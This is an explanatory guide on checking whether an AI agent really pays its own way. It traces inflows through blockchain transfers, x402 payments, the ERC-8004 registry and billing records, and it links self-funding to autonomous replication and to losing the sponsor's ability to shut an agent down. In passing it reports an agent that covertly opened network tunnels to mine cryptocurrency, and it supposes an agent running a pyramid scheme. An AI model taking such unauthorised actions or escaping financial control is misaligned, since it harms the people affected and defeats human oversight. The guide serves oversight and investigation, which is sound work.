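# Tracing who funds an AI agent: creator support, investor money and earned income

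## What it means for an AI agent to pay its own way

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions over time with software tools, such as browsing websites, writing and running code, and using online services. Some agents can also receive and spend money, and people sometimes describe one as paying its own way. To check this claim, an investigator has to find out where the agent's money came from, because the account balance is poor evidence.

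Suppose two agents each hold $500 and cost $100 a week to run. The first agent's creator sends it $100 every week. The second does small programming jobs, for which customers pay a total of about $100 a week. Both balances will probably still be $500 in ten weeks. But if both creators walk away, the first agent can run for only five more weeks, while the second can keep running as long as customers keep coming. Before the creators leave, the only way to tell the agents apart is to check who sent their incoming payments and what the payments were for.

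### Wallets, keys and bills

An agent can hold money on a blockchain, a ledger of transfers that many computers keep identical copies of. Each account is an address, a string of characters that software computes from a public key. Each public key has a matching private key, a long secret number, and anyone who has the private key can sign transfers out of the address. The network checks the signature but doesn't require a name. A wallet is a program or service that stores private keys and signs with them.

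In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, an analysis of AI systems that could sustain themselves without human involvement, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) expect such systems to rely on cryptocurrency because software has no legal identity to show a bank but can hold a cryptographic key. Agents can also use conventional payment systems, such as banks and card networks. Marino and Juels (2025) list several products that let them do so in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*. Purchases made this way leave no public trace.

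Blockchain transfers leave a public record of the sending address, the receiving address, the amount and the time. The record omits the names of the addresses' owners and usually the reason for the payment, so $100 from a creator and $100 from a customer look alike. Transfers are also nearly always final, because a blockchain has no ordinary procedure for reversing a payment. Marino and Juels recount how an agent called Lobstar Wilde, which was supposed to tip somebody $100, sent tokens worth $450,000, a mistake that a bank might have reversed.

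Most cryptocurrencies are awkward for paying bills because their prices swing. A stablecoin is a blockchain token designed to hold a fixed value, usually one US dollar, and USDC is the main one used in agent payments. The company that issues USDC can freeze the tokens at a given address. For each transfer, the sender or a payment service also pays a network fee to the computers that process it.

The fee is usually a small part of an agent's costs. Qu and colleagues list five: model use (the charge for each call to the language model that does the agent's reasoning), outside tools, servers and storage, transaction fees, and the waste from failed attempts and retries. Some agent frameworks make so many model calls that they run up large bills, while the AI company MiniMax reports that an agent on one of its models can run for about a dollar an hour in certain configurations. At that rate, $500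 would run an agent continuously for just under three weeks.

### Where the money can come from

An agent's money falls into six groups, and they behave differently once the creator is gone.

| Source | What it is | If the creator walks away |
|---|---|---|
| Creator support | Top-ups to the agent's wallet, plus any bills the creator pays directly | It ends |
| Investor money | Money from people who buy a token or other stake tied to the agent | The cash in hand remains; more arrives only while people want the token |
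| Outside income | Payment for work from customers whom neither the creator nor the agent controls or funds | It lasts as long as the customers do |
| Trading gains | Profit from buying and selling assets | It can continue, or turn into losses |
| Stolen funds | Proceeds of fraud, hacking and the like | It can continue until somebody stops it |
| Unresolved | Transfers that the evidence cannot place | Nobody knows |

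Creator support includes money that does not pass through the agent's wallet. If the creator pays for the model by credit card, the wallet may show customers' payments coming in and almost nothing going out, and the agent will look much richer than it is.

Investor money can be mistaken for earned income because it comes from strangers. The best-known case is Terminal of Truths, a chatbot with a social-media account. According to Marino and Juels, it received a wallet containing a joke cryptocurrency called GOAT and promoted the token, and the holding rose above $1 million. People who buy a token like GOAT are betting on its price, not hiring the chatbot to do anything. Qu and colleagues write that most of today's agents with their own wallets depend on a single way of raising money, typically issuing such "meme coins".

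Reports of outside income tend to involve smaller sums. Qu and colleagues cite a developer's LinkedIn post about an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and made roughly $200 in a week from a platform's payments to authors. The paper relies on the developer's own account and doesn't give the agent's costs. If the agent ran all week on computing that cost a dollar an hour, it would have cleared about $32. It would have lost money if computing cost more than about $200 in total.

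Trading gains and stolen funds aren't payment for a service, so it would be odd to call them earnings. They still need a category, because an agent that can cover its expenses with them doesn't need a sponsor. Marino and Juels worry about a scenario in which an operator tells an agent to grow its cryptocurrency holdings however it sees fit, and the agent launches a pyramid scheme. They also mention an agent under development at Alibaba that opened covert network tunnels to mine cryptocurrency without being told to. Mined coins have no previous owner, but if the agent wasn't allowed to use the computers for mining, theft seems the closest category.

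Money from unidentified sources needs its own line. For example, a transfer from a large exchange might come from a customer or from the creator's account there. An analyst who counts it as income because no other category fits is assuming that the agent earned it.

### What a sponsor can switch off

How an AI agent is funded matters for safety because of rogue AI, meaning AI that has escaped human control and pursues goals of its own. One ability researchers watch for is autonomous replication. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) breaks it into parts: making money to fund operations, acquiring computing, installing and maintaining copies on new systems, and adapting to obstacles. Making money comes first because the other parts cost money. Marino and Juels go further and argue that the ability to acquire cryptocurrency is practically the same as the ability to acquire resources, because it is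 so easy to buy resources with cryptocurrency.

A creator who pays an agent's bills can shut it down by stopping payment, which takes no technical skill and no cooperation from the agent. If someone else's money covers the bills, the creator loses that option, and any surplus could pay for copies of the agent.

*Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (Dogariu and Pouwelse, 2026) gives an idea of how much depends on continuing income. It describes software for servers that share video files, hold Bitcoin, pay their own rent and buy more servers when they have money to spare. Dogariu and Pouwelse ran the software on replicas of the Bitcoin network and of a marketplace for rented servers. The servers use no language model and follow fixed rules every twelve hours. If a server's lease is about to run out, it passes its remaining money to a richer peer. Otherwise, it tops up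 its rent, then buys a "child" server if enough money would be left over.

In the first run, the founding server got €10,000 and nothing afterwards. The fleet grew to 33 servers within 25 simulated days, and the last one stopped running on day 153. At €98 per server for 30 days, €10,000 pays for about 3,061 server-days. A single server that never copied itself could have run for more than eight years on that sum. Without income, replication only used up the money faster.

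In the second run payments kept arriving, and the fleet held between roughly 40 and 80 servers for 510 simulated days, until the host computer crashed. The servers had no customers. The money came from a program that sent out ten times the rent the fleet needed, partly because about half of the transfers got lost, and that paused whenever the fleet approached the limits of the hardware. Under the table above, this counts as creator support. The run does show that a fleet can replace servers faster than it loses them when money is plentiful. Dogariu and Pouwelse leave to future work whether real customers would supply that money.

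### From Level 1 to Level 2

Qu and colleagues arrange agents along a path of growing independence with four levels, which they describe as a progression along a spectrum.

At Level 1, the agent can use tools and carry out long tasks, but a human sponsor supplies the accounts, computing and means of payment. The sponsor can easily stop the agent by shutting down the process or revoking its credentials. At Level 2, the agent controls funds and buys its own services, and its expected revenue at least covers its operating costs. It still runs on a particular host or through an account that somebody else can close. A Level 3 agent can set up new copies of itself on other machines and pass on its keys and memory, so its line survives if new copies appear faster than anyone can take the old ones down. A Level 4 agent also changes its strategies, tools and code when platforms and markets change,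 and tests the changes before relying on them.

Funding records are mostly relevant to the step from Level 1 to Level 2. Before that step, people can stop the agent by cutting off its money or shutting down its machine. Afterward, only shutting down the machine works, but it works regardless of the agent's balance. By then, though, the creator may have disappeared, and the hosting company may see no reason to act against a customer who pays on time. Level 2 also makes Level 3 affordable, because the agent can spend its surplus on another server.

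The levels need not arrive in this order. The simulated servers copied themselves even in the run where they earned nothing, which is Level 3 behaviour without Level 2 finances. *Personality self-replicators*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, describes something similar for agents like OpenClaw, an open-source framework in which a few text files define an agent that runs on a separate language model. An agent can easily copy the files, but stealing and running the model is much harder. These agents could therefore spread easily, but each copy would depend heavily on outside resources that somebody has to pay for. The essay predicts harm like that done by computer viruses and considers an existential threat unlikely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* calls autonomous replication an existential risk, but it is referring to reliable replication that people can no longer shut down, which is a much more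 demanding condition.

Self-funding also leaves some financial controls in place. Qu and colleagues point out that nobody can disable a cryptographic wallet under the blockchain's own rules. However, in *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain-tracing firm TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) found that 99.6% of the value moving through x402, a protocol by which software pays for web requests, was in USDC, a stablecoin that its issuer can freeze. An agent that earns USDC therefore replaces dependence on a creator with some dependence on an issuer. Marino and Juels accept that such controls weaken their own case, but add that money launderers still use stablecoins.

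### Degrees, periods and ordinary tools

An agent can cover part of its costs with earnings without being self-funding. Suppose the agent with the $100 weekly bill earns $60 a week and its creator leaves. Its $500 will last twelve and a half weeks, rather than the five it would last with no earnings.

The period measured matters as much. An agent that gets $400 for one job and then nothing for three weeks may cover its costs for the month but fail to cover them in three of the four weeks. Qu and colleagues state their break-even condition for "a relevant horizon", such as a day or a week, and they argue that an agent only needs to be profitable in a narrow line of work or intermittently. Anyone who calls an agent self-funding should therefore state the period used, which should be long enough that one lucky job can't decide the result.

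A large gift or token sale complicates this, since it can keep an agent running for years without any earnings. Tokens quoted at a million dollars would cover more than a century at a dollar an hour if the agent could sell them at that price, which is doubtful for a joke currency with few buyers. Such an agent could keep running after its sponsor lost interest, so it would deserve watching. But it is spending down a fixed sum, like the first simulated fleet, and every copy it made would shorten the time remaining. Evidence of agents supporting themselves on their earnings over long periods was still limited in April 2026, according to Qu and colleagues, who regard self-sovereign agents as a near-term possibility.

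Most agents with wallets do not pay their own way. They are commercial tools that spend their users' money on their users' errands. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched a wallet product for agents in February 2026, and PYMNTS's *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents* reports that users can cap what an agent spends in a session and in a single transaction. Under that design, a sponsor can cut off the agent's money. Much of what passes for agent activity may not involve agents at all. After screening out self-payments and other suspicious flows, Hodge estimated that between 0.6% and 7.5% of the remaining $25.62 million in x402 commerce appeared to come from AI agents. Much of the rest may come from ordinary scripts, which leave the same record on the blockchain. These figures measure what agents paid out, so finding out where an agent got its money has to start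 with the transfers into its wallet.

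## Recording an agent's inflows from the blockchain

To list an agent's inflows, an investigator first needs to know the agent's addresses. Some creators publish an address on a website or on the agent's social-media account, but this is weak evidence on its own because anyone can publish someone else's address. It is better to ask for a new message signed with the wallet's private key, or a transfer of an unusual amount such as $0.0137. Whoever passes this test can spend from the address, but that may be the creator rather than the agent. The agent may also have other, undisclosed addresses.

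### Looking the agent up in the registry

A public registry can also help identify an agent's wallets. ERC-8004 is a standard for registering AI agents on a blockchain, and its registry went live on Ethereum in January 2026. The registry is a smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain and can hold money or records. Registering an agent creates a token that represents it, and whoever holds the token is the agent's owner. The registry entry can link to a file describing the agent. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* lets this file list wallets on any blockchain, even one where the agent isn't registered.

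Each agent has two addresses, the owner's and the agent wallet's. Quicknode (2026), a company that sells access to blockchains, warns that confusing them is a common mistake. The address to search is the agent wallet's, which is initially the same as the owner's. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the owner can change the agent wallet's address only with a signature from the new wallet, and that the registry clears the address when the token passes to someone else.

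A changed address is fairly good evidence, because somebody with the new wallet's key agreed to the listing. But if the creator never sets a separate wallet, the registry lists the creator's own address as the agent's, so the creator's salary or savings could show up as the agent's inflows. Creator support would also be hard to see, because the money would already be in the wallet when the agent spent it. Wallets listed only in the linked file are even weaker evidence, because a creator can type in any address.

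Agents can share a wallet, too. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found only 605 different wallet addresses for 746 registered agents, using the owner's address where the registry gave no other. Agents can also switch wallets, so an investigator needs to know which wallet an agent had listed at the time of each payment.

A registry entry is also poor evidence that a working agent exists. Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and review on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from the registry's launch until 13 May 2026, along with the linked files and related payments. They found 173,473 registered agents. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% of those on BNB Smart Chain and 15% of those on Base had both a valid file and at least one declared service, and a declared service may not work.

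On Ethereum, 446 transactions created nearly half of the registrations, and 1% of the owners' wallets held 58.5% of the agents. Some of this concentration comes from platforms that register agents in bulk and then transfer them. On Base, for example, an account associated with the platform Nookplot received 6,975 agent tokens and passed on 6,909. The earliest entries contain especially little information. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) examines the first 10,000, which all date from a period of about eight hours and belong to 394 wallets. Only 2,144 linked to a file, and Liu could read 72 of those files.

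The registry has grown since then. Jin and colleagues counted 386,665 entries on 26 blockchains on 3 August 2026, but their counts for Base and Ethereum are lower than those from May (for Base, 40,591 against 50,985). They took their totals from a public registry interface, whereas Xiong and colleagues read the blockchains' own logs, so the two studies may be counting slightly different things.

### Collecting the transfers

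Once the address list is ready, the investigator picks a cutoff block (a block is a batch of transactions on the ledger) and collects every transfer the addresses received up to that block. Liu also used a fixed block, so that anyone who repeats the search sees the same state of the ledger. Money can arrive in several forms, and a search for one form will miss the others.

Every blockchain charges its fees in a native coin, which on Ethereum and Base is ether. A simple payment of ether is its own transaction. A token such as USDC instead has a contract that keeps a table of balances. When the contract moves tokens from one address to another, it adds an entry called a Transfer event to the blockchain's log. The event contains the sender, recipient and amount, so the investigator searches for events with one of the agent's addresses as the recipient.

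Ether can also move while a contract is running, for instance when a trading contract pays out the proceeds of a sale. These internal transfers are neither separate transactions nor token events, so the investigator needs a trace, a step-by-step record of what happened during the transaction, to find them. Traces can also help show who was behind a payment from a contract. Xiong and colleagues found 157 reviewers' wallets whose first money had come from a contract, and identified the address that triggered the payment for 155 of them.

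The raw data are easy to misread. The log stores USDC amounts in millionths of a dollar, so an entry of 1,000,000 means $1, as Circle, which issues USDC, explains to developers. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026), an analysis by a company that sells blockchain data, describes other sources of error. The USDC contract forwards each call to a second contract, so a list of calls shows every payment twice. Scammers also issue counterfeit tokens with familiar names and send them from addresses that resemble real ones, which creates a false trail of funding. Investigators can detect these fakes by comparing the full addresses of the sender and the token contract with the real ones.

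Missing data are harder to notice. Bitquery's records for Base went back only 58 days, so a search of an earlier month would have found no payments even if there had been thousands.

A simple sum will catch many of these errors. For each asset, the opening balance plus all inflows, minus all outflows and fees, should equal the balance at the cutoff. If an agent started with 1 ether, received 2, spent 1.5 and now has 1.8, the search missed 0.3 ether of inflows, quite possibly from an internal transfer.

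### Leaving out money that isn't new

Some of the transfers on the list will be the agent's own money moving between its wallets, and the investigator has to exclude them. They include transfers from one blockchain to another, which pass through a bridge, a service that takes tokens on one chain and releases or creates them on the other. The incoming transfer may not show the original sender, so the investigator has to match it to the outgoing one by amount and time.

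If the list of the agent's addresses wrongly includes one of the creator's wallets, top-ups from that wallet will look like transfers between the agent's own wallets and be left out of the ledger. If the list omits one of the agent's wallets, transfers from it will look like payments from an outside party.

The investigator also removes refunds from the agent's inflows. If an agent pays a hosting company $50 and gets $20 back, it has spent $30 on hosting and earned nothing. When the agent refunds a customer, the investigator subtracts the refund from the customer's original payment.

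In a swap, the agent trades one asset for another, and both transfers usually appear in the same transaction. Suppose an agent receives 0.1 ether when ether costs $2,000, and later swaps it for 230 USDC. The ledger should show an inflow of $200 from whoever sent the ether and a trading gain of $30. It should not show a $230 payment from the exchange. (Selling a token tied to the agent is a different matter, because it can bring in investor money.)

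Each entry also needs its dollar value on the day it arrived, because at today's price a rise in ether would make an old contribution look larger than it was. On days when prices move sharply, an hourly price is better. Xiong and colleagues converted network fees into dollars using the closest hourly price within two hours of each transaction. For joke tokens like GOAT, the ledger should record the number of tokens and mark the dollar value as doubtful.

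### How an x402 payment reaches the ledger

An x402 payment is easy to misread because a go-between submits it. Suppose an agent sells market reports for five cents each. In the sequence that Ling, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*, describe, a sale would go like this:

1. The customer's software asks the agent's server for a report.
2. The server replies with the web status code 402, "Payment Required", and gives the price, the token it accepts and the address to pay.
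3. The customer's software signs an authorisation for five cents and repeats the request with the signature attached.
4. The server passes the signature to a facilitator, which checks that it is valid and that the customer has enough money.
5. The facilitator submits the authorisation to the blockchain and pays the network fee. The server may prepare the report before or during this step.

Money moves only at the last step, so a payment could fail after the server has done the work. The ledger should therefore include only completed transfers.

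On Ethereum-type blockchains such as Base, the standard version of x402 relies on Ethereum's *ERC-3009*, also known as EIP-3009, which lets one party sign a token transfer and another submit it. The payer signs six values: the payer's address, the payee's address, the amount, a start time, an expiry time and a random number called a nonce. The USDC contract checks that the authorisation is within its time limits, that nobody has used the nonce before, and that the signature matches the payer's address. It then adds an AuthorizationUsed event to the log, moves the money and adds the usual Transfer event. For one five-cent report, the record would look like this:

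| Part of the record | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Transaction, "from" | The facilitator's address |
| Transaction, "to" | The USDC contract, or a contract that the facilitator uses |
| AuthorizationUsed event, "authorizer" | The customer's address |
| AuthorizationUsed event, "nonce" | The random number from the authorisation |
| Transfer event, "from" | The customer's address |
| Transfer event, "to" | The agent's wallet |
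| Transfer event, amount | 50,000 (five cents) |

The two "from" fields hold different addresses. The one in the Transfer event is the payer, because the five cents left that account. The one in the transaction only submitted the payment and paid the fee. Bitquery found that 20 wallets submitted nine-tenths of the signed payments on Base, to 74,942 sellers, and that a single address had funded all 20. An investigator who took the transaction's "from" address as the payer would wrongly conclude that almost 75,000 sellers had the same backer.

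### Why counts of x402 payments are upper bounds

The blockchain doesn't record the request or the 402 reply, and none of the six signed values describes the purchase. An x402 payment therefore looks the same on the blockchain as any other USDC transfer under EIP-3009. People also sign such transfers to pay online shops, deposit money at trading venues and move it between blockchains.

Xiong and colleagues count every transaction in which an AuthorizationUsed event and a Transfer event have the same payer. They treat the total as an upper bound on x402 payments in USDC, because unrelated transfers also fit this pattern. Those unrelated transfers can account for most of the money. On the Arbitrum blockchain in August 2026, 97.5% of the money in transfers that fit the pattern went to a single bridging contract, according to Bitquery.

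Jin and colleagues count only payments that went through known facilitators, which had published 105 addresses on Base. This excludes many unrelated transfers, but it also misses payments through any facilitator that isn't on the list. The filter greatly affects the dollar total. Jin and colleagues found 11.64 million payments worth $639,049 on Base in the 30 days to early August, while Bitquery counted 9.7 million signed transfers of all kinds, worth $35.9 million, for August. The different periods can hardly explain a 56-fold gap in value when the counts are so similar.

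Solana, another blockchain with a lot of x402 traffic, has no AuthorizationUsed event. An x402 payment there looks like any other token transfer where someone other than the sender paid the fee.

For a single agent, the seller's server logs can show whether a transfer was an x402 payment. If the logs are genuine and include a paid request with the same nonce as the AuthorizationUsed event, the transfer was an x402 payment for that request.

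### Payments and reviews in the registry study

Some payments reach the agent through an intermediary's account. Under the Agent Commerce Protocol (ACP), a system for hiring agents, the client's money goes into a shared escrow contract. When the job is finished, the contract sends the money, minus fees, to the agent. The agent's ledger therefore lists the escrow contract, not the client, as the payer. An investigator can usually identify the client by using the job number in the payout event to find the event that opened the job, which includes the client's address. It is harder to prove whose money paid for the job, because the original deposit has no job number.

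Xiong and colleagues also found that none of the ACP payout addresses in their data matched a wallet listed in the ERC-8004 registry. An investigator who took an agent's addresses only from that registry would miss its ACP income.

Because of these problems, the study assigned a payment to an agent only if it went directly to a wallet that no other agent listed at the time. Among agents on Base with at least one such payment, the median total received was $0.70 and the mean was $16.74. At a running cost of a dollar an hour, $0.70 would last 42 minutes. Each agent may have received more, since the method leaves out escrow payments and shared wallets. As estimates of earnings, the figures could also be too high, because they would include any top-up that a creator sent as a signed transfer.

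Reviews are weak evidence that an agent has real customers, because ERC-8004 lets any address other than the agent's owner or an authorised operator leave one without evidence of a purchase. On each of the three blockchains, at least 98.7% of reviews had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, 93.8% of reviewers sent no signed USDC transfers during the study period. Posting a review on Base typically costs about a quarter of a cent.

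Xiong and colleagues also flagged 90.6% of Base reviewers because their first money traced back to the same source as other reviewers'. This suggests that a few people wrote many of the reviews, although strangers who withdraw from the same exchange can also share a funder. A small number of reviews, 669 on Base, are more useful because they included the nonce of an x402 authorisation. All but one of these could be traced to a payment into the ACP escrow contract.

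Some reviews contain claims about income. The study found 732 entries on Base tagged "revenues", with an average value of about 1,640, presumably in dollars. Anyone could have entered these numbers, so they don't belong in a ledger.

### A sample ledger

Here is a month of inflows for an invented agent, assuming ether stays at $2,000. The investigator has already removed a $20 refund from a hosting company, a transfer from the agent's second wallet and 1,000 units of counterfeit USDC.

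| Sender | Amount | Asset | Value on the day | Provisional source | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address the creator has publicly signed for | 200 | USDC | $200 | Creator support | High |
| One unfamiliar wallet, in 40 signed transfers | 2 | USDC | $2 | Outside income | Low: the payer could belong to the creator |
| ACP escrow contract, for a job with a named client address | 18 | USDC | $18 | Outside income | Medium: there is a job record, but the client could belong to the creator |
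| Large exchange | 0.05 | Ether | $100 | Unresolved | None: the exchange pools many people's money |
| Contract that sells the agent's token (found in a trace) | 0.1 | Ether | $200 | Investor money | Medium: the buyers could include the creator |
| Unfamiliar wallet | 5 million | Joke token | Quoted at $4,000, doubtful | Unresolved | Low: no known reason for the transfer |

The agent received $520, plus a large number of joke tokens that would far exceed that amount if the ledger valued them at their quoted price. Only $20 of the $520 looks like payment for work. Outside income would rise to $120 if the money from the exchange came from a customer, and it could be zero if the creator controlled the unfamiliar wallet and paid for the escrow job.

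## Bills and earnings that never reach the blockchain

An investigator who lists every transfer into an agent's wallet can still be wrong about whether the agent covers its own costs. The agent looks richer than it is if somebody else pays its bills, and poorer if customers pay somebody else for its work. To correct these errors, the investigator needs ordinary payment records, such as invoices and bank statements.

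Both errors are easy to make because agents often rely on accounts in a person's name, since they have no legal identity to show a bank. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of projects that combine the two technologies, notes that a wallet lets an agent make payments without human approval, but the operator can still shut down its models or servers.

### Costs that somebody else pays

Suppose an agent's wallet receives $200 from clients in a month and spends $50, while the creator pays the agent's $400 model bill by credit card. The agent cost $450 to run and earned $200, so it lost $250. Its wallet balance still rose by $150, but only because the creator paid the model bill.

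An agent may pay its creator back for a bill charged to the creator's card, in which case the bill isn't creator support. In a forum post, *What happens when AI agents need to pay OpenAI themselves?*, a developer whose agent can earn USDC complains about having to act as its "payment bridge" to OpenAI, turning the USDC into a card or bank payment. On the blockchain, such a reimbursement could look like the creator taking profits. The investigator should count the reimbursement as the agent paying for its model, and leave the card charge out of creator support.

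Free credits can hide part of the cost even from someone who has the card statement. The AI company Anthropic gives subscribers monthly credits, $100 on its Max plan and $200 on its Ultra plan, to spend on its API, through which software calls its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *How do I pay for my Claude API usage?*, these credits go toward usage before any the customer has bought. If the agent in the example really used $500 of model calls and a free credit covered the first $100, its full cost was $550 and its loss was $350. The $100 is a subsidy from the provider, not outside income, because nobody paid the agent for work. It probably ends when the creator cancels the plan.

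Some credits are one-off promotions. Anthropic's *Extra usage credit for Pro, Max, and Team plans* describes one of $20 to $200, depending on the plan. It has no cash value and subscribers can't transfer it, so an agent couldn't use it to rent a server. The investigator should therefore record only the part the agent used.

An agent's usage is harder to price under a flat-rate subscription. Anthropic's *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* confirmed in October 2026 that agents built with its software kit count toward a plan's usage limits when the user is signed in with that plan. Within those limits, the creator pays the same amount however many calls the agent makes.

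The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) estimates, without giving a source, that one OpenClaw agent running all day could use $1,000 to $5,000 of model calls at API prices, compared with $200 a month for a Max plan. At $1,000 a day, a month's use would cost 150 times the subscription price, yet the article puts the gap for heavy users at more than fivefold. Both could be true if few agents run at full capacity, but an investigator can't use either figure as a standard multiplier.

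It is better to report both what the creator paid and what the agent's usage would have cost at API prices. The second figure is probably closer to what the agent would pay on its own, since individual Claude plans accept only credit cards.

The billing rules also change. The Next Web reported that from 4 April 2026 subscribers could no longer run OpenClaw on their plans. The Decoder's *Claude subscriptions get separate budgets for programmatic use* then reported that Anthropic would move agent use to a separate credit at full API rates in mid-June. Anthropic paused that change and said that third-party apps still drew on subscription limits, which is hard to reconcile with the April report. An agent's bill could therefore change a lot even if its work stayed the same, so an investigator needs to know which rule applied to the account in the month being investigated.

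Servers can be free to the agent too. If the creator lends it an old computer, the investigator can use the rent of a similar server as the cost. (Computing that the agent took without permission belongs with stolen funds.)

Sponsored network fees are usually a minor subsidy. Coinbase's x402 facilitator covers them free for the first 1,000 transactions a month and charges a tenth of a cent for each one after that, so 10,000 sales in a month would cost $9. Some wallet services also cover fees, including Bankr, which does so on certain blockchains, according to Base's developer guide. These fees matter only when the agent charges tiny prices. An agent that sells answers for a tenth of a cent makes nothing on each sale after the first 1,000 in a month, even before it pays for its model.

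### Earnings that go through the creator

Suppose a freelance marketplace pays $300 into the creator's bank account for the agent's work, and the creator keeps $60 and forwards $240 to the agent in stablecoin. On the blockchain this is a $240 top-up, and the agent appears to have earned nothing. The marketplace's payout record shows that the agent earned $300, assuming the clients had no connection to the creator. The investigator should replace the top-up with the $300 in earnings, because adding the two together would count $240 twice.

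The creator may have kept the $60 as profit or used it to pay the agent's hosting bill. If it paid for hosting, it is an operating cost that the agent's earnings covered. If the creator had forwarded $350 instead, $300 would be relayed earnings and $50 would be creator support.

The payout may also be smaller than what the clients paid. If they paid $330 and the marketplace took a $30 commission, the ledger can show either $330 of income and a $30 cost, or $300 of income. The agent's profit is the same either way, but the investigator has to use one method throughout.

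A creator who already freelances might sell personal work and the agent's work through the same account. To separate them, the investigator can compare the order numbers and delivery times on the marketplace statement with the agent's logs. If the agent wasn't running at a job's delivery time, the payment for that job probably isn't the agent's income.

Even x402 payments can bypass the agent's wallet. Coinbase lets a seller direct them to a business account, a personal account's deposit address or a wallet the seller controls. If the creator chooses a personal account, the sale appears on the blockchain, but a search of the agent's wallet won't find it. If the creator then withdraws the money to a bank, the investigator would need Coinbase's or the bank's records to trace it. The receiving address is easier to find, because the agent's server includes it in the 402 reply to anyone who asks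 for a price.

Income that the creator relays to the agent still counts as income, but the agent depends on the creator to receive it. If the creator closes the marketplace account or stops forwarding the money, the agent could run out of funds while its customers are still paying.

### Matching invoices, payments and usage

An invoice shows what a provider charged, but not necessarily which agent ran up the bill or whose money paid it. The investigator therefore has to match it with a usage log and a payment record. In the example with the free credit, the match could go like this:

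1. Find the agent's usage. Anthropic's *Usage and Cost API* lets an account holder break down usage by API key, a secret string that identifies the software making the calls. If the agent has its own key, the investigator can price that key's usage, which comes to $500.
2. Check the credit balance. The account started the month with $50 of credit, the creator bought $400, and Anthropic added $100 for free. After $500 of usage, $50 should remain.
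3. Find the $400 purchase on a card statement, allowing for tax, and note whose card it was.
4. Search the agent's wallet for transfers to the creator that might be repayments.

If step 2 doesn't balance, another agent may be using the account, or some credits may have expired. Credits bought from Anthropic expire after a year, and unused monthly credits expire at the end of the billing cycle.

The investigator should assign each cost to the month in which the agent used the service, because the payment can fall in a different month. A creator might buy $600 of credit in March for an agent that uses $200 a month until the end of May. Automatic reloading, which buys more credit whenever the balance falls below a set level, can also charge the card just before a month of low use. Customers on monthly invoicing pay after they have used the service.

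Cost data can also be misread or incomplete. Anthropic's cost report gives amounts in cents, so the 123.78912 in the sample record in Anthropic's *Get Cost Report* should mean about $1.24. Reading it as dollars would overstate the cost a hundredfold. The report leaves out the cost of one service level, Priority Tier, and calls made from Anthropic's web playground have no API key attached. An agent's own logs may not match the bill exactly, because Anthropic charges for some requests that the agent's software abandoned before the answer arrived.

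Income has to be checked the same way. For a marketplace job, the investigator looks for the order, the payout that included it and any transfer from the creator to the agent. For an x402 sale, the server's reply to a paying customer includes a reference to the blockchain transaction. Coinbase has no invoicing or reconciliation product, so the seller has to save these references. Sellers can also turn on signed receipts, which are better evidence than a log entry. But the seller's own server signs them, so a creator who controls the server could produce a receipt for a sham sale.

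### Who can get the records

| Record | What it helps establish | Who holds it, besides the account holder |
|---|---|---|
| Model invoices and credit history | What the model cost, and how much free credit covered | Model provider |
| Usage log | Which agent ran up the cost | Model provider |
| Server invoice | What hosting cost | Hosting company |
| Card or bank statement | Who paid a bill or received a payout | Bank or card issuer |
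| Payout report | What customers paid, the commission and where the money went | Marketplace or payment processor |
| Exchange account history | Whether a stablecoin transfer began as a bank deposit | Exchange |

The creator is often the account holder for all six and can get them without anyone's permission. Each company has only its own part. A model provider, for example, may know that an agent used $500 of calls but not whether it has any customers.

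An auditor usually needs the creator's cooperation to see billing records. At Anthropic, for example, only someone with an administrator or billing role can buy credits or change the payment method, and getting the cost data requires an administrator's key. The auditor should download the records directly, or at least watch the creator do it, because anyone can edit a screenshot.

Genuine records can still be incomplete, since a creator might hand over the records for one model account and leave out a second. The auditor can look for other providers on the creator's card statements and compare the usage log with the agent's activity. If the agent kept writing posts on a day with no calls in the log, it was probably using another account or a model running on somebody's own computer.

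Government bodies can sometimes get records without the creator's help. The U.S. Code (2011) requires providers of electronic communication and remote computing services to disclose certain customer records in response to a subpoena. These include the customer's name, the length of service and the "means and source of payment", such as a card or bank account number. The Code doesn't require the government to notify the customer. A company that rents out servers would plausibly count as a provider of remote computing services.

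The IRS's *Chief Counsel Advice 1124019* (2011), a memo from the US tax agency's lawyers, shows how officials might use this power. The agency wanted to know which bank account a taxpayer used to pay a cable company. The memo advised that the agency could use this law to summon records of where the payments came from if the company also supplied the taxpayer's internet or telephone service. The same approach could reveal whose card pays for an agent's server. Private researchers couldn't use it because they can't issue government subpoenas.

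### What an outsider can estimate

A researcher without any of these records can start with the wallet's outgoing payments. Qu and colleagues name two services, OpenRouter and AI/ML API, that sell access to AI models for cryptocurrency. If an agent is clearly active but its wallet has no payments to services like these, someone else is probably paying for the model or running it on their own hardware.

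Public prices give a rough estimate of the cost missing from the blockchain. Suppose an agent posts 300 replies a day using Claude Sonnet 4.6. The Next Web listed the model in April 2026 at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. A token is a word or part of one. If each reply takes 2,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens, the model costs about $95 over 30 days. If the agent reads long conversations first and each reply takes 20,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, the model costs $675. Spending of only $50 a month from the agent's wallet wouldn't cover either bill.

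But this depends on knowing the model. If the model costs a tenth as much, the low estimate falls to about $9.50, which the wallet could easily cover. Failed attempts and background work that the researcher can't see would push the cost back up.

Earnings are harder to estimate from outside. If a marketplace profile shows 20 completed jobs at $15 each, the agent may have brought in $300 before commission. The profile doesn't show which bank account received the money or whether the creator did some of the jobs. If the creator sent $240 to the agent's wallet that month, the researcher can note that the transfer might be earnings the creator passed on. Without the payout record, the researcher should keep the transfer in the ledger as a top-up.

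## Identifying the creator and the creator's top-ups

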